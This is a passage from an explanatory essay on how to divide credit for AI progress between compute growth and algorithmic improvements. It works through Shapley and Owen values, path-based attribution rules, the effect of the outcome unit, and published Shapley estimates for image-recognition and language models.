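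The formula doesn't give meaningful shares when performance barely changes. Mertens and colleagues also compared the smallest models from major developers that could reach a fixed, modest score. The compute needed fell 50-fold, which subtracted 1.4 from the log-odds, but better techniques offset this loss, and the log-odds rose by only 0.1 overall. Compute's "share" would therefore be about −1,400%. The 50-fold reduction in compute is a better summary here than any percentage.

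### Current growth rates

In February 2026, Ho guessed that software progress was making training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The guess includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions after it has learned to predict text. For compute, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Together these give

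compute share = log 5 / (log 5 + log 10) = 0.70 / 1.70 = 41%

The table shows how the share changes with each rate. The columns cover Epoch's 90% interval for compute growth, a factor of four to six per year.

| Software progress per year | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 5-fold | Compute grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| 3-fold | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 41% | 44% |
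| 50-fold | 26% | 29% | 31% |

Uncertainty about compute growth changes the compute share by about six points in any row, while uncertainty about software progress changes it by about 41 points in any column. For a given rate of compute growth, faster software progress always means a lower compute share, so Ho's 80% range for software progress converts directly into an 80% range of 29% to 70% for the compute share. An older Epoch AI analysis recommended using compute growth of four to five times a year. The midpoint, 4.5, gives a compute share of about 40%, with a range of 28% to 68%.

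The 58% and 41% shares rest on different estimates of software progress, so the drop doesn't show that compute has become less important. Ho and colleagues estimated software progress at a little under threefold a year, but they measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer estimate is a personal guess about a wider set of improvements. Central estimates in the studies that Ho reviewed run from about 3 to 20 times a year, which would put compute's share from 59% down to 35%.

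A tenfold yearly gain raises the same doubt as the 22,000-fold one. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold gain each year would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency. Ho finds this hard to believe given how similar the two designs are, and suggests that better data and techniques that work better at scale explain much of the gain.

The two rates may also cover different years. The compute figure is an average since 2020, while Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In a year when compute doubled and software improved tenfold, compute's share would be 23%.

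### What goes into each factor

Multiplying the factors also requires counting each improvement in only one of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of double counting. A company's training run uses 60% of its chips' maximum speed. The company buys more chips, the larger number is harder to coordinate, and usage drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The compute figure already includes the extra operations from this 1.5-fold recovery, so the recovery should not also count as an algorithmic gain. If compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold, counting the recovery twice would raise the algorithmic figure to 4.5 and lower compute's share from 59% to 52%.

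Overlap between innovations can similarly inflate the algorithmic factor. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of innovations whose separate gains multiply to 21.7, but whose combined gain was only 7.9.

What counts as an algorithm can change the share even more. The 2026 essay on algorithmic progress guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about 10 times as efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year. It counts better data, post-training and better use of hardware separately. If core algorithms are the only factor besides compute, fivefold yearly growth in compute gets 86% of the credit, compared with 41% under Ho's broader guess.

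## The Shapley value: averaging over every order

In the 1953 paper *A Value for n-Person Games*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of people earn by cooperating. Applied to AI progress, the rule averages each factor's credit over every order in which the factors could change. It gives one answer where the sequential method gives several, and it doesn't require the gains from compute and algorithms to multiply.

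### From players to factors

A game in Shapley's sense consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a value to every group of them. Game theorists call these groups coalitions. The value v(S) is what the members of coalition S can earn without anyone else, and the empty coalition earns nothing. When player i joins S, the earnings rise by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This is i's marginal contribution to S, and it usually depends on who is already in S. A cook adds a lot to a business that has a kitchen and little to one that doesn't.

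If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives their marginal contribution to the group already inside, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random".

With n players there are n! orders (n! is 1 × 2 × … × n), but many of them put the same people in the room before player i. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula:

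credit of i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. They can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i.

For AI progress, the players are factors such as compute and algorithms. A coalition is the set of factors at their new levels while the rest stay at their old ones, and its value is the improvement over the old system. The formula therefore combines all the corners that the sequential method would use across its possible orders.

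### Half of the interaction each

In the invented example, where error falls from 60 to 20, compute accounts for 20 of the 40 points (50%) if it changes first and 30 (75%) if it changes last. Its Shapley value is the average, 25 points or 62.5%. Algorithms account for 10 points if they change first and 20 if they change last, an average of 15. Each factor's share is the gain it produces alone plus half of the 10-point interaction.

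With two factors, the formula simplifies to

compute share = 1/2 + (gain from compute alone − gain from algorithms alone) / (2 × total gain)

which here is 50% + 10/80. The factor that did more alone always gets more credit, and the difference between the two credits equals the difference between the solo gains. When the interaction is large compared with the solo gains, both shares are close to 50%.

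The table applies this to cases from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Factor | Share if first | Share if last | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three old and three new SAT solvers, combined | Hardware | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| siege and Glucose | Hardware | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Grasp and MapleSat19 | Hardware | 2% | 97% | 50% |
| 1989 digit reader | Training data | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| Capability = min(A, T) × T | Compute | 9% | 100% | 55% |

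The Shapley share doesn't show how much of the gain needed both factors. It is 50% in two of the SAT solver comparisons, but a third of the gain needed both factors in the combined comparison, while almost all of it did with Grasp and MapleSat19.

### Three factors and six orders

A developer can use extra compute to train a bigger model, train on more text, or both. Suppose the new compute in the invented example went to both, and someone measured every combination.

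| What has changed | Error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Bigger model | 48 | 12 |
| More text | 56 | 4 |
| New algorithms | 50 | 10 |
| Bigger model and more text | 40 | 20 |
| Bigger model and new algorithms | 34 | 26 |
| More text and new algorithms | 46 | 14 |
| All three | 20 | 40 |

Three factors can change in six orders, and each order divides the 40 points differently.

| Order | Bigger model | More text | New algorithms |
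|---|---|---|---|
| Model, text, algorithms | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Model, algorithms, text | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Text, model, algorithms | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Text, algorithms, model | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Algorithms, model, text | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Algorithms, text, model | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 18 | 8 | 14 |

The bigger model gets 45% of the credit, the extra text 20% and the algorithms 35%. The formula gives the same result. The bigger model adds 12 points when it comes first, 16 when it comes second, after either of the other factors, and 26 when it comes last. The probability is 1/3 for coming first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second, and 1/3 for coming last, so the weighted average is 18 points.

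Erdil and Besiroglu justify the averaging with a standard idea from algebra. Averaging a result over every ordering of its inputs gives a value that doesn't depend on their order. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each extra factor, so four factors have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Other rules besides averaging also give an answer that doesn't depend on order. The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four conditions, or axioms.

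Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the whole improvement. Crediting each factor with the points that would be lost without it fails this condition, because in the two-factor example those losses add up to 50 points instead of 40.

Symmetry requires that two factors get equal credit if they add the same amount to every combination of the other factors, even if one is hardware and the other is an idea.

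The null player axiom gives no credit to a factor that never changes the outcome. FlashAttention saves time but not operations, so it would get no credit when comparing models' performance at a given number of operations.

Additivity applies when the outcome is a sum. If progress means total points gained on a mathematics test and a reading test, a factor's credit must be the sum of its credits on the two tests. Credits add in points, not percentages. If compute is credited with 25 of the 40 points gained on one test and 2 of the 10 gained on the other, its overall share is 27 of 50, or 54%, not the average of 62.5% and 20%.

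According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, Shapley's original list had only three axioms. The efficiency axiom there also covers null players.

The proof that only one rule satisfies these conditions starts by splitting the total gain into blocks, each of which appears only when a particular set of factors is in place. The two-factor example has three blocks: 20 points that need only compute, 10 that need only algorithms and 10 that need both. Any factor a block doesn't need is a null player and gets no credit for it. The factors it does need are interchangeable, because the block appears only when all of them are in place. Symmetry therefore gives them equal credit, and efficiency requires their credits to add up to the size of the block. By additivity, each factor's total credit is the sum of its credits from all the blocks.

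In the three-factor example, the bigger model produces 12 points alone, 4 more that also need the extra text, 4 more that also need the new algorithms, and 6 that need all three factors. Its credit, calculated the same way, is 12 + 4/2 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 18. When a block is negative, as in the digit reader, where the gains overlapped, the factors share the loss equally.

### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

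In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticised a popular use of the Shapley value in machine learning, which is to explain a model's prediction by treating its inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age, as the players. Among other things, they criticised the additivity axiom. They argued that the sum of two games has no clear meaning, and quoted a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" but less innocent than the others.

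Without additivity, other rules also satisfy the remaining conditions. Kumar and colleagues describe one that gives equal credit to every factor that has any effect. Under that rule, compute and algorithms would get 20 points each in the invented example. They would also get 20 each if compute alone produced 39 points, algorithms alone produced one, and the two didn't interact. Few people would accept that division, so some further condition is necessary, though it needn't be additivity.

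*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a factor's credit not fall if its marginal contribution to every combination rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is also the only method that satisfies these three axioms. Young published the result in a journal in 1985.

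Strong monotonicity rules out, for example, dividing the total in proportion to the solo gains. In the invented example, that rule would give compute two-thirds of the 40 points, or 26.7. If the algorithms had been better, they might have produced 20 points alone instead of 10, for a total gain of 50. Compute would still add 20 points to the old algorithms and 30 to the new ones, but the proportional rule would cut its credit to 25. The Shapley value gives compute 25 points in both cases. Compute's percentage share still falls, from 62.5% to 50%, because the total is larger, so a lower share doesn't mean that compute contributed less.

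Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, defended the original axioms in a different way, by showing that they are enough to determine a game's Shapley value even when applied only to games formed by adding and subtracting its subgames. For AI progress, a subgame is the same comparison with some of the factors held at their old level. This makes additivity easier to accept, since it doesn't have to apply to sums of AI progress and unrelated games.

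Economists had a similar problem with measures of inequality, which depend on several sources of income in ways that don't simply add up. Anthony Shorrocks adapted the Shapley value to it in a 1999 paper, published in a journal in 2013. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method for nonlinear economic models. They list uses that include differences in wealth by race and the take-up of disability insurance. In one of their worked examples, a variable that has no effect alone gets half of the effect it produces with another variable. They also note that the method divides only the change from a baseline. In the invented example, no factor gets credit for the 40% of questions that the old system already answered correctly.

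### Equal credit for unequal factors

Suppose neither new compute nor new algorithms improves performance alone, but together they do. In each order, whichever changes last gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each half. The split would be the same if compute had grown a million-fold at a cost of a billion dollars and the algorithmic change had taken one researcher a week, because the formula doesn't include the size or cost of a change.

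Kumar and colleagues found the same behaviour in models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one is far larger than the others. They consider this equal split uninformative.

However, the equal split makes sense when both factors are indispensable, because nothing in the performance figures distinguishes them. An unequal split would need other information, such as what each change cost. But a 50% share then means only that both factors were necessary, not that a dollar was worth as much spent on one as on the other, or that the two were equally hard to obtain.

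### How the list of factors changes the answer

The equal split also depends on how many factors the analyst counts. If a bigger model, more text and new algorithms are all indispensable, each gets a third, so the two kinds of scaling get two-thirds between them. If the analyst merges model size and text into a single factor called compute, that factor gets half, even though the systems and their performance are the same.

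Researchers who study AI progress have chosen different sets of factors. Erdil and Besiroglu use compute, data and algorithms, so two of their three factors are forms of scaling. Ho and colleagues use four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the efficiency with which algorithms use each. If every factor were indispensable, scaling would get two-thirds of the credit under the first list and half under the second. In practice the factors also produce gains separately, so the choice of list usually matters less.

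Adding more entries for one side doesn't always increase its credit. Kumar and colleagues show that listing a redundant input, one that carries the same information as another, can change the credit of all the inputs. The table applies their example to the two-factor case, with the algorithmic improvement described as one technique or two.

| How the new algorithms appear on the list | Compute share | Algorithms' share |
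|---|---|---|
| One factor | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Two techniques, either of which is enough | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Two techniques, both of which are necessary | 58.3% | 41.7% |

The changes come from the interaction, which is credited to whichever side completes the set. If either technique is enough, compute is credited with the interaction whenever at least one technique comes before it, which happens in two-thirds of the orders. If both are necessary, compute is credited only when both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. The example matters for AI because new training techniques often have overlapping effects, and there is no natural limit to how finely someone can divide them.

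### Grouping factors with the Owen value

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It uses the Shapley value twice, first to divide the total among the groups, treating each as a single player, and then to divide each group's share among its members. If the bigger model, the extra text and the algorithms are all indispensable, and the first two are grouped as scaling, then scaling and algorithms each get half the credit. Scaling's half is split equally, so the bigger model and the extra text get a quarter each.

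Averaging only over the orders in which each group's members change consecutively gives the same result. In the three-factor example, with model size and text in one group, this removes the two orders in which algorithms change between them. The second grouping below puts text with algorithms, as someone might if the same researchers chose the text and designed the training method.

| Grouping | Bigger model | More text | New algorithms | Share of model and text together |
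|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 | 14 | 65% |
| Model with text | 17.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Text with algorithms | 19 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 66.3% |

The first grouping restores the 62.5% from the two-factor example. Under the Owen value, dividing compute into finer parts never changes its total.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) considers two groups, such as manufacturers and sellers, where no member of either group can contribute without every member of the other. The Owen value gives the two groups equal credit, even if one has two members and the other has twenty.

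But the Owen value requires the analyst to choose the groups in advance, because the performance figures don't determine them. The analyst has to treat model size and text as two forms of the same thing, and algorithms as something else. This grouping is natural for a question about compute and algorithms, but less natural for a study that treats data, compute and algorithms as three separate causes.

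### Combinations that nobody has built, or could build

Computing the Shapley value requires the performance of every combination of old and new factors. Kumar and colleagues object that in machine learning this means evaluating a model on cases unlike any in its training data. Their example is a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the first two. If the analyst changes the first two and leaves the third alone, they create a case that can't occur, but the model's prediction for it still affects the credits.

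They cite a serious example from Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that a popular explanation tool creates. The tool's explanations then made the models look fair.

Training compute grows with the product of model size and the amount of training text. An analyst who treated all three as separate factors would need to know how a bigger model would perform if trained on more text with no extra compute. Such training is impossible if the model reads all of the text. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by not treating compute as a separate factor. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their equation's predictions are meaningless for systems with far more data than compute, because processing an image takes at least some operations.

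*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further, arguing that Shapley explanations can give no credit to an input that matters and some credit to one that doesn't, partly because the formula includes combinations that an explanation should leave out. One response is to average only over certain orders, such as those in which causes change before their effects, but this gives up symmetry.

The problem of missing combinations also affects other attribution methods. With two factors, a sequential counterfactual needs one missing combination and the Shapley value needs two. With three factors, they need two and six. Adding logarithms needs none, but only because it assumes how the factors combine.

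Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad estimate. Suppose the error for old algorithms with new compute in the invented example was estimated at 40 but is really 30. Correcting it raises the compute share from 50% to 75% if compute changes first, but raises the Shapley share only from 62.5% to 75%. But the Shapley share is also affected by mistakes in the estimate for new algorithms with old compute, which the compute-first order doesn't use.

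The objection does not apply when all the combinations were observed. For example, the 50% share for hardware in the SAT tests involves no extrapolation. For large language models, the unobserved combinations are estimated from fitted equations, so the Shapley share is only as reliable as those equations.

### A fair division is not a causal finding

Even with perfect data, a Shapley credit is an average of effects, not the effect of any particular change. In the invented example, new compute adds 20 points with the old algorithms and 30 with the new ones. Compute's credit is the average, 25 points, which no experiment on the four corners would give.

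For a decision about compute, one of the original figures is usually more useful than their average. A developer that already has the new algorithms can expect 30 points from buying the new compute. Kumar and colleagues make the same criticism of Shapley explanations for people who want to change a model's decision about them. In their example, an input of 1 gives a score of 2 and receives a large positive credit, but raising the input any further lowers the score. Likewise, a large credit for past increases in compute doesn't show that the next increase will help.

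They also question whether an average of many comparisons is a good explanation. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, neither was necessary, but the temperature was, and people tend to prefer the necessary cause as the explanation. The Shapley value would give two-thirds of the credit to temperature and a sixth to each mutation. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't show which of the three factors were necessary.

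Despite these objections, the marginal contributions are still causal. If someone ran all four combinations, the 20 and the 30 would both be measured effects of new compute. Only averaging them rests on a principle of fairness, which no experiment could confirm or refute.

Readers may mistake the average for a measurement. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what a Shapley analysis of a model represents, but still used it to decide whether the model was ready for release. Publishing the sequential results alongside the average would make this mistake less likely. Audoly and colleagues praise an economic study that reported one order in its main text and checked several others. For the invented example, publishing both would mean reporting a compute share of 62.5%, with a range of 50% to 75% depending on the order.

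## Why the methods disagree: the path taken and the unit used

All of these methods can be shown on a map where moving east means more compute, moving north means better algorithms, and altitude is performance. The old system is at the south-west corner and the new one is at the north-east corner. Every path between them gains the same total altitude, but the amount gained while moving east, which is credited to compute, depends on the path.

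### Credit along a path

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give a general formula for this. They treat a slanting path as a long series of tiny steps, each due east or due north, and credit each factor with the altitude gained on its own steps. With P for performance, x for the position from west to east and y for the position from south to north,

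credit to compute = ∫ (∂P/∂x) dx along the path

credit to algorithms = ∫ (∂P/∂y) dy along the path

Here ∂P/∂x is the slope towards the east, the performance gained per unit of added compute while algorithms stay fixed. ∫ means adding up all the steps. The two credits always sum to the total gain.

| Method | Path |
|---|---|
| Sequential, compute first | East along the southern edge, then north |
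| Sequential, algorithms first | North along the western edge, then east |
| Shapley value with two factors | The average of those two |
| Aumann-Shapley rule | The straight diagonal |
| Divisia index | The path developers actually took |

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) divides up changes in electricity costs by splitting the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does, but does not mention game theory.

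The game theorists Shapley and Robert Aumann published the diagonal rule in 1974 for games with so many small players that no single one matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applies the rule to neural networks, crediting each part of an input for its effect on the output as the whole input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its real value.

The economist François Divisia proposed the Divisia index in the 1920s for prices and quantities that change continuously. For AI, it would value each increase in compute at what extra compute was worth at that moment, given the algorithms then in use. The path need not be straight. For example, Ho and colleagues sketch a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate.

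Continuous data rarely exist, so economists usually compare two dates. In *Divisia price and quantity indices*, Balk (2005) found that every index based on two dates is equivalent to following some particular curve between them, so using one means assuming a path, even if the path is never stated.

### The area between two paths

If better algorithms never change what extra compute is worth, every path gives the same answer. Otherwise, two paths differ by the interaction that accumulates over the area between them:

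compute's credit on the northern path − compute's credit on the southern path = ∬ (∂²P/∂x∂y) dx dy over that area

The term ∂²P/∂x∂y measures how much a small improvement in algorithms raises the gain from a small increase in compute. It is the four-corner interaction for one tiny square of the map, and the double integral adds up the squares.

In the invented example, where error falls from 60 to 20, the interaction over the whole map totals 10 points. Compute gets 20 points along the southern edge and 30 along the northern edge. On the diagonal, it gets 20 plus the interaction south-east of the line. If the interaction is spread evenly, compute gets 5 of those points, for a total of 25, which equals its Shapley value. It gets 30 if all the interaction lies south-east of the line and 20 if none does. The error rates at the four corners are the same in every case, so measuring them can determine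 compute's Shapley value but not its share on the diagonal.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules agree for every choice of start and end only if the outcome is a sum of terms that each depend on a single factor or are a plain product of different factors.

This doesn't contradict the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies its axioms, because that proof allows each factor only its old or new value. When factors can also take values in between, more rules satisfy the axioms. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reported that only methods based on a single path satisfy a similar list of axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrected this, showing that averages of several paths satisfy them too.

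Choosing between the diagonal and the edges therefore requires another condition. Sun and Sundararajan review results on cost sharing, where each participant's demand starts from zero. The diagonal rule follows from requiring that people pay in proportion to their demands when the cost depends only on the sum of those demands. The Shapley average follows from requiring that nobody's share falls when their own demand rises. Each result also needs several less distinctive conditions, and Sun and Sundararajan only suspect that both results carry over to attributing changes.

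### What counts as a straight line

The diagonal path also depends on the scale of the axes. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, a straight line means that compute and algorithms both grow at steady percentage rates, while on ordinary axes it means that both grow by steady amounts. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that stretching an axis unevenly changes the diagonal's answer but not the Shapley value, because the Shapley value uses only paths along the edges of the map, and those paths stay on the edges after stretching.

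Logarithmic axes connect the diagonal to the log-additive decomposition. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, study errors in banks' loss forecasts and illustrate the problem with a simple sales forecast. The forecast was 16 units at $2 each, or $32, but the firm sold 10 units at $1 each, or $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price, while correcting it second attributes $10. They also describe a formula called the logarithmic mean Divisia index:

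credit = total change × (log growth of the factor / log growth of the product)

The formula attributes $13.11 to price, close to the Shapley value of $13. It divides the change in proportion to logarithms but gives each credit in dollars. For a product like this one, the credits are exactly those of a straight path on logarithmic axes.

### One set of gains, four compute shares

Ho and colleagues' estimates for 2014 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and million-fold growth in compute, can show how much the unit matters by itself. In their preferred model, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. A simple version is

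reducible loss = (algorithmic efficiency × compute)^−0.05

with both factors, and therefore the loss, starting at 1. All gains in this formula are scale-invariant.

| Algorithms | Compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 1.000 |
| 2014 | 2023 | 0.501 |
| 2023 | 2014 | 0.607 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 0.304 |

Compute accounts for 0.499 (71.7%) of the total fall of 0.696 if it changes before algorithms, and 0.303 (43.5%) if it changes after. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 57.6%, and its logarithmic share is 58.0%.

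The sequential answers are 28 percentage points apart even though the gains multiply. The interaction is negative because each tenfold gain in effective compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so a factor removes more loss if it changes first. If the outcome is measured as the logarithm of reducible loss, the interaction disappears and every method gives 58.0%.

The diagonal path on logarithmic axes also gives compute a share of exactly 58.0%, even when the outcome is loss. This is because performance here depends only on effective compute, and compute supplies 58.0% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute at every step of the path. The Shapley share is close to this because the diagonal splits the interaction almost evenly, into parts of 13.7 and 14.5 percentage points. The diagonal on ordinary axes gives compute 62.0%.

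The shares change if the path bends. Suppose algorithms improved steadily, but compute grew 100-fold in the first half of the period and 10,000-fold in the second. Compute's share of the fall in loss would be 55.6%. If the 10,000-fold growth came first, compute's share would be 60.3%, because multiplying compute by a given factor reduces loss more when more loss remains.

The formula simplifies a model that treats model size and data separately. When Ho and colleagues fitted a version that used only total compute, it predicted the results of held-out models far worse. The example isolates the effect of the unit and is not a better estimate of compute's share.

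### How far the unit can move the Shapley share

Shapley values and logarithmic shares match closely partly because the exponent is small. The table keeps the same two gains but changes the outcome. The second loss row uses the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern transformer. The perplexity row assumes an exponent of 0.05 and a reducible loss that starts at 3. The floor doesn't affect that row because it multiplies every perplexity by the same number.

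| Outcome | Compute first | Compute second | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log effective compute | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Reducible loss, exponent 0.05 | 71.7% | 43.5% | 57.6% |
| Reducible loss, exponent 0.093 | 81.2% | 32.0% | 56.6% |
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 20.9% | 54.8% |
| Effective compute | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 50.0% |

Measuring progress in loss makes the sequential answers differ widely but barely moves the Shapley share away from the log share. Further down the table, the interaction is larger and pulls the Shapley share towards 50%. A Shapley share near 50% may therefore reflect the unit more than any balance between compute and algorithms.

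The diagonal on logarithmic axes gives 58.0% in every row. This consistency is a good reason to prefer the diagonal when gains are scale-invariant, but the percentage can vary between rows if the old and new curves have different slopes.

### Shorter steps

Much of the disagreement between the two sequential orders comes from changing each factor all at once. If both factors in the worked case grew steadily over nine years, an analyst could update them one year at a time. Compute's share of the fall in loss would then be 59.6% if compute went first each year and 56.4% if algorithms did. The gap between the two orders shrinks from 28 percentage points to about three because the yearly steps stay close to the diagonal and enclose little area.

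*Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) studies the same procedure for the value of financial assets. As the steps get shorter, the sequential decomposition converges to a limit that depends on the path the factors actually took, much like a Divisia index. Each factor's credits for successive periods also add up to its credit for the whole period, which isn't generally true of Shapley values calculated between two distant dates.

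Short steps also avoid the most speculative combinations of algorithms and compute. A single comparison between 2014 and 2023 requires estimating how well 2014 algorithms would perform with 2023 compute, while a yearly comparison requires this only for last year's algorithms with this year's compute.

Ward and colleagues tested how much this can matter by training a classifier on 600 points clustered along a diagonal band, where two features deserved about equal credit. They then added points from the empty regions on either side, where the true pattern was lopsided. With 200 such points, the Shapley method gave one feature up to six times as much credit as the other, while the straight-line method changed relatively little. The new Shapley answer wasn't wrong, since the classifier had learned more about the regions that the Shapley paths cross. Without those points, the Shapley answer had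 depended on how the classifier extrapolated into those regions.

AI systems also lie along a band, because compute and algorithms improved together. A path method that follows the band still requires experiments, because it needs the slope in each direction separately. Researchers have to test this year's algorithms with a little less compute, or last year's with a little more.

### What to check in an estimate

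Even with perfect data, two compute shares can differ for four reasons:

- The path. A share from a single order can differ greatly from an average or a diagonal, and the difference usually grows with the length of the period.
- The outcome scale. The simplest test is to repeat the calculation in another unit. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition, replacing accuracy with log-odds, and their Shapley shares moved by less than three percentage points.
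- The start and end systems. In the earlier comparison of frontier models, different choices moved the log share from 81% to 61%. No change of path or unit would correct for an unrepresentative pair of models.
- The grouping of factors. Besides splitting or merging entries on the list, an analyst can average over cases that should stay separate. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites. Both prices double, but the number of cheap website clicks rises 100-fold, so the average price falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents. Spending rises by $299. Using the average price, the Shapley value credits price with about −$2,400 of the change. Treating the two kinds of click separately, it credits the price increases with about $150.

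## Published Shapley estimates for image recognition and language models

The best-known Shapley estimates for AI progress come from two studies by overlapping teams, one on image recognition and one on language models. Both fit an equation to past models, then use it to predict how combinations of algorithms and compute that nobody built would have performed. The share they attribute to compute ranges from 29% to 95%, mainly because they compare very different pairs of models.

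### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the approach using 124 models tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any one paper and left out reimplementations of older models. Their fitted equation is

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012. For AlexNet itself, everything after the first number in each line is zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61. The real figure was about 0.63.

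The year terms represent algorithms. The equation has no term for how a network works, so a 2016 model counts as having better algorithms than a 2012 model only because it is four years newer.

Since accuracy is a product of two curves, the coefficients don't convert directly into shares. The table gives the Shapley shares instead.

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
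| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | unchanged |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | unchanged |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
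| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Algorithms get between 24.9% and 70.6% of the credit. Compute mostly gets between 30% and 50%, although the paper's text gives the range as 30% to 55%. Data gets between 12% and 28% in the pairs where the amount of data changed. The two highest shares for algorithms come from the two pairs that used the same number of images, so the credit was split only between algorithms and compute.

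The language study counts extra data as part of compute scaling, so it is fairer to compare it with the sum of the last two columns, which ranges from 29% to 75%.

In the log-odds check mentioned earlier, the largest change is in data's share between AlexNet and ViT-e, which rises from 14.8% to 17.2%.

The published table also lists how far the error rate fell between each pair of models, but the figures for AlexNet to ResNet50 and AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 can't be right. The table gives a drop of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet50 and 10.4 from ResNet50 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The other rows imply that the first drop was about 13.8 points. The ResNeXt-101 figure is also inconsistent with the other rows. The shares come from the fitted equation, so these mistakes may not affect them.

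A bigger limitation is that the shares have no confidence intervals, although the estimates behind them are very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. At the slow end of that interval, the algorithmic share would be much smaller than the one in the table.

### Language models

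Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models released between 2012 and 2023. They collected more than 400 models and kept the 231 for which they found the publication date, the number of parameters, the size of the training set, and the perplexity on one of three standard text collections. They then limited each paper to three models, which removed about 50 of the 231.

Their equation starts from a scaling law with two terms, one for the loss caused by a model being too small and one for the loss caused by too little training text. They augmented it by letting both terms shrink as time passes. With their central estimates, it is

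loss = A / (N^0.068 × e^(0.004t)) + B / (D^0.040 × e^(0.036t))

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training set, t is time in years, and A and B are constants that differ between text collections. The equation has no floor, because the data were too noisy to give a believable one.

The halving time follows from the exponents. Time lowers the second term as much as a doubling of the training text would after

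(0.040 / 0.036) × ln 2 = 0.77 years

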